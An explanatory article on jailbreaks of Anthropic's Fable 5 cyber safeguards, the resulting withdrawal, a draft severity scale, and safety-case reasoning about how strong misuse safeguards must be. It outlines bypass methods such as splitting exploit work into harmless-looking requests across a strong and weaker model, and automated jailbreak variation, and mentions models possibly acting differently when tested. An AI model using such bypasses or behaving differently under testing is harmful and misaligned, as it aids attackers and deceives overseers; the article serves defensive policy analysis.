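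On 12 June, Anthropic said only that the technique had identified vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it added that Fable 5 had also written exploit code, but still described the work as routine defence. Anthropic may not have seen all the evidence by 12 June. But it lists exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block. The administration could therefore be right that the safeguards had failed to block something they were meant to, and Anthropic could be right that an attacker gained nothing from it. They disagreed about which of these points should decide whether the model stayed available.

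The tests before release had hinted at this problem. ALICE had reported that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently. Most of the other testers were trying to complete offensive tasks, so they had little reason to look for requests that were forbidden but gave an attacker no advantage.

### A stricter filter and a return to service

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon to review the finding, then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company says Fable 5 may still provide information in a very small share of cases, but without enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and attackers can look for variations.

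Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Tom's Hardware notes that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier probably did more to reassure the government than to remove a serious danger.

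On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the negotiations had brought "significant progress" and noted that the company had committed to work with the government on security assessments. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

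Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also opened a HackerOne programme where outside researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and began to set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

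The 30-day records could have helped show whether anyone else had used Amazon's technique before the shutdown. Anthropic did not mention searching the records for this in either of its June announcements. The result would have been useful evidence for both sides, since a technique used only by its discoverers would be less urgent than one already circulating among attackers.

Anthropic acknowledged that the stricter filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a developer's blog, paddo (2026) recalls that users thought the returned model had become less intelligent. An outside benchmark test then showed that the model's weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

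### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Their Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

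| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | existing tools or weaker models can do the same | the output matches that of experts or greatly speeds up their work |
| Breadth | the technique works on a single vulnerability | it works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | one or two prompts are enough |
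| Discoverability | finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | it is public, or very easy to find |

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the finding CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Reasons for raising it include a particularly dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a link to other open findings that makes the combined risk much worse.

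Anthropic illustrates the role of capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have given an attacker something valuable. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because the vulnerability is well known and every scanner detects it.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique is also CJS-0, because much weaker models could do the same work. But if an assessor found even a small capability gain, the other axes would count, and the draft gives conflicting guidance on discoverability. The technique could get the highest score on that axis because asking a model to repair a codebase is such an obvious idea, or zero if Amazon counts as a trusted reporter that kept the details confidential.

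### Who sets the baseline?

A company that rates jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in finding that other models can do what the jailbroken model did. In the Amazon case, Anthropic chose the comparison models and ran the tests, and five of the eight models it names for the exploit demonstration were its own. Each capable model a company releases therefore raises the baseline for the next one. A given jailbreak then gets a lower score, even though attackers can do more in total. The scale measures how much danger one jailbreak adds, so a government that wants to know the overall level needs another measure.

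How often the weaker models succeed also matters. Suppose Fable 5 finds a certain type of flaw in 90% of runs, and a weaker model finds it in 2%. Both models can find it, but an attacker who checks 1,000 vulnerable programs once each would find about 900 flaws with Fable 5 and 20 with the weaker model. The comparison would also be unfair if testers showed the weaker model which part of the code to check after Fable 5 had found the flaw there. *Redeploying Fable 5* gives no success rates or prompts for the comparison, so readers cannot check either point.

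An independent body such as CAISI could make the baseline more credible. It could keep a dated list of reference models and ordinary security tools, run each with the same instructions, and count the successes. The list would need regular updates, and assessors would have to state which version they used. The answer for Log4Shell would be clear at either date. A difficult new vulnerability would need more runs, because a weaker model might find it only occasionally.

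### What if findings combine?

Two jailbreaks that each look minor can be dangerous together. For example, one technique might get a model to write exploits for a certain kind of flaw, and another might get it to erase the traces of a break-in. Each is narrow and would score low for breadth, but someone with both can use the model for much more of an attack.

The draft scale lets assessors raise the level in such a case, but it does not specify by how much, and it relies on someone noticing the connection. Assessors could easily miss one if different people handle the two reports, or if a finding rated CJS-0 is no longer tracked. A more reliable rule would be to assume, whenever a new report arrives, that one attacker knows all the open findings, and to score the new technique both on its own and combined with them.

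Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, describes a similar problem, in which a task is split between a strong model and a weaker one. Trajectory Labs attacked the model for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, however, its testers split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without ever showing Fable 5.1 the target or the overall objective.

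Four of the ten sessions produced a working exploit with a weaker model's help. In three, the weaker model assembled the exploit from Fable 5.1's material. In the fourth, an attack on Log4Shell, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the parts as separate harmless tasks and ran the script that combined them, while the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at the target.

Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1. If so, the capability gain is zero and the sessions are CJS-0. But the company does not report testing this in the sessions. Testers could find out how much Fable 5.1 contributed by having the weaker model attempt the same four tasks without it, with the same time and human help.

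### What changed in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1 did well in the other external tests. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for only two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions, and both were dual-use. In a separate test on files with known vulnerabilities, the attacker got the model to identify flaws but not to produce a working exploit. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5 against its own automated attacker. It had changed the tasks and grading since June, so it retested both models rather than rely on the earlier 5% figure.

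Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. This is weaker than its June statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as one that is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack on a model that could help attackers a lot. A universal jailbreak that takes experts weeks to find might therefore get a lower rating. Anthropic again says that it does not expect perfect classifiers, but it no longer states how many days they should last.

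Anthropic now lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in source code. It had already done so for Opus 5 in July, while otherwise keeping Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. It may write inputs that demonstrate a flaw, but not working exploits. Less than three months after the shutdown, Anthropic was therefore allowing most of what Amazon's technique had got Fable 5 to do. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the behaviour was low-risk, though Anthropic set both the old and the new rules itself.

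Because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, the company gave it a wide safety margin. In the Firefox test, the model without safeguards wrote a full exploit in 98.0% of attempts, up from 88.4%. Fable 5.1 still produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, partly because the classifiers trigger less often on defensive coding, but it is more likely to block a request than Opus 5. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so comparing their scores gives an estimate of how much the safeguards lower performance for honest users. paddo puts the gap at 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, and says the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

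The next version arrived on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exercise from the new system card in which experts had 16 hours to complete difficult tasks with Mythos 5.2, one of them involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model has not reached its next threshold for biological risk, but considers it a modest improvement on earlier models. A bypass of Fable's safeguards becomes more valuable as the underlying model improves.

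Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model with two sets of safeguards, as in June. But organisations that do legitimate security or biomedical work can now apply for access to Mythos through expanded verification programmes, so some of them can do the high-risk dual-use work that Fable blocks.

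## How much resistance is enough: a safety case for misuse safeguards

Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to decide whether the bypass of Fable 5 justified a recall. A company can settle part of that question before release by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two versions for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous skill. Once a model has the skill, the developer needs a control case, which depends on the safeguards.

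*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a control case for an imaginary developer. The developer has to argue that its AI assistant, with safeguards on, adds no more expected harm than a threshold the developer chooses. It also chooses how to measure harm, such as by deaths per year or money lost.

### Naming the threat

The attacker in this safety case is a novice with little experience in the field and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one route. This narrow description makes the claim testable, because experts can list the requests this person would need to make.

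It also leaves out many real attackers, such as the state-sponsored group that used Claude Code for espionage. The developer therefore has to argue separately that the model can't push the risk over the threshold in any other way. The evidence for this is experts' interpretation of capability tests, and they can overlook a way. This is a bigger problem in hacking, where there are many ways to do damage.

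Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are unusually easy or unusually close to harmless work. If attackers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest. The results for Fable 5 fit this reasoning, since both jailbreaks in its public bounty involved simpler tasks with legitimate uses. But the method depends on experts correctly judging which tasks attackers can most easily get help with.

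### Measuring the attacker's effort

A red team then attacks the system, and the developer records how many of the listed requests each tester has got the system to fulfill after each hour of work. A grader scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model gives without safeguards. The result is a curve for each tester, which is more informative than the time to a first jailbreak because it also shows how much work the remaining requests take.

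The testers are free to rephrase requests, split them into parts and start with the easiest. A real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order, so this freedom makes the safeguards look weaker than they are, which is safer than making them look stronger.

However, any red team is tiny compared with the public. One user among millions may find a jailbreak that every tester missed, and a novice can then copy it. Clymer and colleagues address this by having the red team keep working for as long as the model is deployed. The testers search social media for jailbreaks and can buy them on black markets with as much money as a novice would have. If a jailbreak becomes easy to find, the measured effort falls at once. This answer is convincing for public jailbreaks but much less so for those that circulate in private groups.

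Testers might also have reasons not to try hard. For example, someone who owns shares in the company may not want to delay a launch. The hypothetical developer hires contractors without shares, pays them a bonus for the risk they demonstrate, and drops any who do much worse than the rest.

The safety case also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that recognised a test might refuse more firmly than it would in use. Clymer and colleagues answer that a model would need some reason to help novices cause mass harm, and that models did not seem able to keep up such a pretence through safety testing. The claim about ability dates from 2025, and developers would have to check it again for each new model.

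### Counting bans and repairs

Testers keep their accounts during the main test because banning them would waste their time. Instead, the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time it would take to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

Suppose this team needs eight hours per new account, and an attacker loses five accounts on the way to a jailbreak. Bans then add 40 hours to the attack. But criminals can use methods that the team can't legally try, such as stolen identities, so experts have to adjust the figure. Their adjustment may matter more than the measurement, because five bans add only 50 minutes if the attacker can get each replacement from a reseller in ten minutes.

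The hypothetical developer also retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has found. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests in an afternoon, before any retraining. A real attacker would take longer because they have other work to do between questions, so the test also triggers retraining after every three fulfilled requests, assuming that a novice can't use more than three answers a day.

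An attacker could get around this assumption by collecting hundreds of answers on the first day and reading them later. That would work for questions the attacker can foresee, but less well for those that arise only when a step fails. Anthropic reports that experts describe the processes behind such weapons as prone to failure. A cautious developer could still allow more than three answers.

### From hours of work to expected harm

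Clymer and colleagues turn the red team's results into a risk estimate with what they call an uplift model. Suppose an attacker makes Q requests a day when nothing blocks them, so r requests take r/Q days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q),

where p(t) is the chance of success after t days. In other words, safeguards delay the attacker but otherwise change nothing. To get the expected harm, the developer combines this with the number of attempts a year, the time attackers are willing to spend, and the damage from each success. The uplift is the difference between this harm and the harm expected if the company had not released the model.

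In an invented example, ten people a year start a project, and everyone who finishes succeeds. The project takes 300 days without the model and 100 days with an unguarded one. Evading the safeguards adds 60 days. The share of people still willing to continue after t days is e^(−t/m), where m is their average patience.

| Situation | Days to finish | Successes per year if average patience is 50 days | Successes per year if average patience is 100 days |
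|---|---|---|---|
| Model not released | 300 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Released with safeguards | 160 | 0.41 | 2.02 |
| Released without safeguards | 100 | 1.35 | 3.68 |

If attackers are willing to keep trying for 50 days on average, the safeguards remove 71% of the risk that the unguarded model would add. At 100 days, they remove only 52%, and the remaining uplift is four times as large (1.52 successes a year instead of 0.38). The red team's result is the same in both columns, so the time it takes a red team to bypass a safeguard can't show on its own that the safeguard is strong enough. That also depends on how persistent real attackers are, which a red team can't measure.

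Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their inputs are highly uncertain and that some of the model's assumptions are false. They argue that developers can choose cautious values and that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also warn that too much caution leads to false alarms and burdens companies for no reason. The model is probably more reliable for comparing two safeguards than for proving that risk is below a threshold, since a wrong guess about the number of attempts affects both safeguards equally.

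### After the launch

The developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they show how to check whether it is short enough. They simulate a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless and people already partway through a project speed up. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a month is fast enough.

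This reasoning fails if an attacker can cause large-scale harm within days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave fast harms as an open question.

The safety case also requires the safeguards to stay in place. The evidence for this is the developer's own commitments and the lack of any outsider who seems both motivated and able to remove them. But a developer can also leave a gap itself, as Anthropic did when its filters did not cover contractors' chats for 11 months. A developer could strengthen this part of the argument by regularly measuring what share of its traffic each classifier checks.

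### How often a system is open, and for how long

A simpler model shows what prevention and repair each contribute. Let F be the average time from one repair until a new working universal jailbreak appears, and let L be the average time it stays usable. A working universal jailbreak is then available for a fraction L/(F + L) of the time, and these periods begin at a rate of 1/(F + L).

If F is 30 days and L is 3 days, the system is open 9% of the time. Doubling F or halving L reduces this to 4.8%, but the two changes affect attackers differently. The last column of the table assumes that the lengths of openings follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are much longer than average.

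| F | L | Share of time open | New openings per year | Openings that last two weeks or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 days | 9.1% | 11.1 | one in about 10 years |
| 60 days | 3 days | 4.8% | 5.8 | one in about 18 years |
| 30 days | 1.5 days | 4.8% | 11.6 | one in about 1,000 years |

Faster repair hinders an attacker who needs two weeks of uninterrupted help far more than rarer jailbreaks do, but it barely hinders one who needs a single short session. The number of openings rises slightly when L falls, because the system spends more time closed, with the next jailbreak still to be found. Faster repair helps against short attacks only to the extent that fewer people hear of a jailbreak before it stops working. To protect against harm that takes one session, a company has to increase F, limit who has access, or keep the dangerous ability out of the model.

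Some attackers can pause and resume at the next opening. They would need about 154 days to get 14 open days if the system is open 9.1% of the time, and about 294 days if it is open 4.8% of the time. Against them, doubling F and halving L work equally well.

The most dangerous openings may not show up in the average L. Suppose the company repairs 95% of jailbreaks in one day but does not notice the other 5% for 41 days. L is still 3 days and the system is open 9.1% of the time, as before, but openings of two weeks or more now occur about once every two years instead of once every ten. Companies should therefore track their slowest repairs as well as the average.

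Anthropic's safety case for its 2025 safeguards allowed for highly effective universal jailbreaks being public on 10% to 20% of days. If each takes three days to repair, a new one would appear 12 to 27 days after the last repair. That may be acceptable when the threat is the kind of slow weapons project Anthropic had in mind.

### Repairing a defence from a few examples

*Rapid Response* (2024) tests how well a developer can repair a defence after seeing only a few successful jailbreaks. The researchers gave five repair methods a small number of examples of each attack, then measured how often new attempts of the same kind succeeded, how often altered versions succeeded, and how many harmless requests the repaired defence refused. Their own approach, "jailbreak proliferation", uses a language model to write many variations on the observed jailbreaks for use as training material. Most defences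 improved as they saw more examples, and the strongest defence benefited most from additional generated variations.

Anthropic uses this technique and reports that it substantially reduces the success of attacks similar to the observed ones, but helps less against those that differ more. Results against the more altered attacks better indicate how safeguards will hold up against persistent attackers, who will change a blocked jailbreak and try again. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that British and American government testers built a system that automates this process, and that it turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. A fix that only weakens a jailbreak may therefore leave attackers with a good starting point for the next one.

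A jailbreak stays usable until the company has both noticed it and fixed it. Suppose noticing takes two and a half days and the fix takes half a day. With F at 30 days, halving the time to fix lowers the share of time that a jailbreak is usable from 9.1% to 8.4%, while halving the time to notice lowers it to 5.5%. Since retraining a classifier can take less than a day, companies probably have more to gain from better monitoring and from bounties for reporting jailbreaks.

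Anthropic says it aims to strengthen its classifiers "within days to weeks", depending on the threat. If F is 30 days, the system is open 9% of the time when L is three days and 32% of the time when L is two weeks. Under an October 2024 plan, which Anthropic (2026) still publishes in its policy's version history, the company can change the model's instructions to reinforce the safety rules as a stopgap if it cannot fix a jailbreak immediately.

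Frequent repairs may also block more honest users. One round of retraining in an experiment by Sharma and colleagues raised false positives on difficult biology questions by 3.6 percentage points. If each of 11 repairs a year did the same, the total increase would be about 40 points. A company can limit this by also retraining on harmless requests, but it has to measure false positives after every repair.

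### What company policies and laws require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published policies for severe risks. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) with three sets of public rules. ASL-3 is the set of protections Anthropic first switched on for Claude Opus 4. The EU Code of Practice is voluntary and helps developers of general-purpose AI models comply with the EU's AI Act.

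| Policy or rule | What it asks of misuse safeguards | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability | none for resistance |
| Anthropic, July 2026 policy | a strong case that attackers can't reliably and sustainably get around them | none for resistance |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | no general figure, but a threshold for each safeguard |
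| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | a safety case for models with dangerous abilities | none for resistance |
| EU Code of Practice | enough robustness under pressure such as jailbreaking | none for resistance |
| California's SB 53 | a published framework that the company follows | for harm: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| New York's RAISE Act | a published safety framework | 72 hours to report a safety incident |

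None of these policies or rules states how long safeguards must withstand an attack. Anthropic's "several days" for Fable 5 came closer, but it applied to one model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU code, adopts a threshold for severe harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. To derive a required level of resistance from that threshold, a company would need something like the uplift model, with estimates of how many people will try to bypass the safeguards and how long they will persist.

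There are good reasons for a policy not to set the number of hours a safeguard must withstand attack. The same safeguard may last a week against one team and an afternoon against another, and a company could meet the target by hiring weaker testers. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which measures will be enough, so it asks for strong arguments instead. It admits that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and recommends that third parties decide. Without third parties, a company that writes "sufficiently" or "strong" into its policy also judges whether it has met that standard.

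Anthropic's policy contains two comparisons that outsiders could in principle check. The company promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It also plans to improve its internal red team until the team is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in the company's established bounties combined. The classifier promise sets a rather low minimum, since an automated attack has already beaten the original system.

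Google DeepMind's procedure is closest to the approach of Clymer and colleagues. Google DeepMind (2025) says it improves a set of safeguards step by step and develops a safety case alongside them. A later update added explicit decisions about whether the remaining risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). This makes the reasoning easier to examine, but the strength of the requirement still depends on who reviews the case and what they accept.

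OpenAI lets a developer argue that malicious users can't get dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. Good monitoring can therefore partly make up for weak resistance to jailbreaks. Under the F and L model, this seems to work for slow projects but not for harm that takes one session.

OpenAI had to apply its standard to a more dangerous model in September 2026, when it designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. This means that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had written in its framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out that the framework did not yet specify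 responses to Critical capabilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported on 19 August that OpenAI was preparing another version.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) supports this claim partly with cyber jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused far more requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. The results are evidence of improvement, but OpenAI did not say what score Astra had to reach. If it published each safeguard's threshold before testing, readers could see whether the model had passed.

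### GOV.UK Chat, a product with less at stake

GOV.UK Chat runs on Claude and answers questions about British government services, such as tax, benefits and driving, using only published guidance. Before the first large pilot, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reported that staff had produced bad outputs in internal tests and that jailbreaking remained possible. The pilot went ahead because ordinary users were very unlikely to see such outputs, and the service relied on guardrails and close monitoring to limit the remaining risk.

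In two pilots of GOV.UK Chat, more than 10,000 people asked about 26,500 questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) counts 508 jailbreak attempts and reports that the guardrails stopped all of them. If these attempts were typical and independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The count may also miss successful jailbreaks that looked like ordinary conversations, since it includes only attempts the service recognised.

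A 0.6% success rate would probably be acceptable for GOV.UK Chat. A successful attacker might get an offensive reply or a false statement about tax and post a screenshot, which would embarrass the government. Someone who wants dangerous help from Claude has little reason to look for it through a tax assistant. A safety case could therefore rest mainly on how little the system can do, with a modest amount of red-teaming to check this.

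Ordinary mistakes are likely to matter more than jailbreaks. In the service's latest assessment, 90% of answers were accurate, and the system answered 88% of the questions it was meant to cover. Many inaccurate answers were only incomplete, but a person who relies on one could miss a benefit or a deadline. Stricter filters would not correct these answers and could leave more questions unanswered.

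The safeguards also affect speed. An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average, and users liked a version that began showing the answer before it was finished. The service would have to redesign some of its guardrails to offer this, presumably because they now check complete answers.

The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced the assistant's full launch in May, after safety checks that involved the AI Security Institute. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users that week. More users mean more attempts, but the harm from each success stays small as long as the assistant only answers questions. The service is experimenting with agents that could complete tasks for people. An agent that could change a benefit claim would need a new safety case, and 508 blocked attempts against a question-answering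 system would be poor evidence for it.

### When blocking harmless work adds to the risk

False positives in a service like GOV.UK Chat are mostly an inconvenience, but in cybersecurity they can also make attacks easier. Suppose that each year a filter prevents two serious attacks but delays the repair of 1,000 software flaws. If attackers exploit 0.3% of those flaws during the delay, the filter causes three attacks, one more than it prevents. The uplift model could include this effect as a higher chance of success for every attacker, but a safety case based only on attackers' requests to the model would omit it.

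According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the limits will also stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI adds that its checks may interrupt long agent tasks and work that does not appear directly related to cybersecurity. It expected more friction at launch than it wants in the long run.

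Companies can reduce these burdens by applying strict filters more selectively. OpenAI has Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and gives selected testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities before extending it to more defenders. Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from certain classifier blocks but keeps monitoring them. A company can then require stronger safeguards against misuse by unknown users without imposing the same rules on a hospital's security team.

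A single false positive rate is a poor basis for deciding whether a safeguard is too strict. A 1% rate could mean that everyone occasionally has to rephrase a question, or that a small group of specialists can't use the model at all. The developer should report the rate for the people most likely to need help with borderline requests, and estimate what the safeguard stops them from doing.

### When attackers can use a free model

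Safeguards on a commercial model protect nobody from attackers who can get the same help from a freely available one. The uplift model can show when this is true. In the example with an average patience of 50 days, suppose a free model cuts the project from 300 days to 160. An attacker using the commercial model with safeguards also needs 160 days, so that model adds no risk. Without safeguards, it would cut the time to 100 days and add almost one success a year. If the free model also cut the time to 100 days, the safeguards would make no difference to this attacker.

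Free models can lower the resistance a commercial system needs, but only for tasks they can do about as well. Some evidence supports this argument. In the study of split biology questions, a strong open-weight model gained nothing from GPT-5's help, and FAR.AI's quick success against DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows that some openly available models offer little resistance. The argument is much weaker where the newest commercial model is far ahead, as Mythos 5 was in writing exploits. The developer also has to compare complete tasks, since a free model may answer each question but fail to combine the answers into a working plan.

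Even where the argument is correct, it can encourage companies to weaken their safeguards one after another. For a related reason, Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI prefers honesty about such limits to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

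OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's. If the other developer's safeguards lasted three days against a given team, OpenAI could weaken its own so that they lasted four days instead of ten and still meet that last condition. The main protection is therefore the judgement about overall risk, which would be more credible if an independent body made it.
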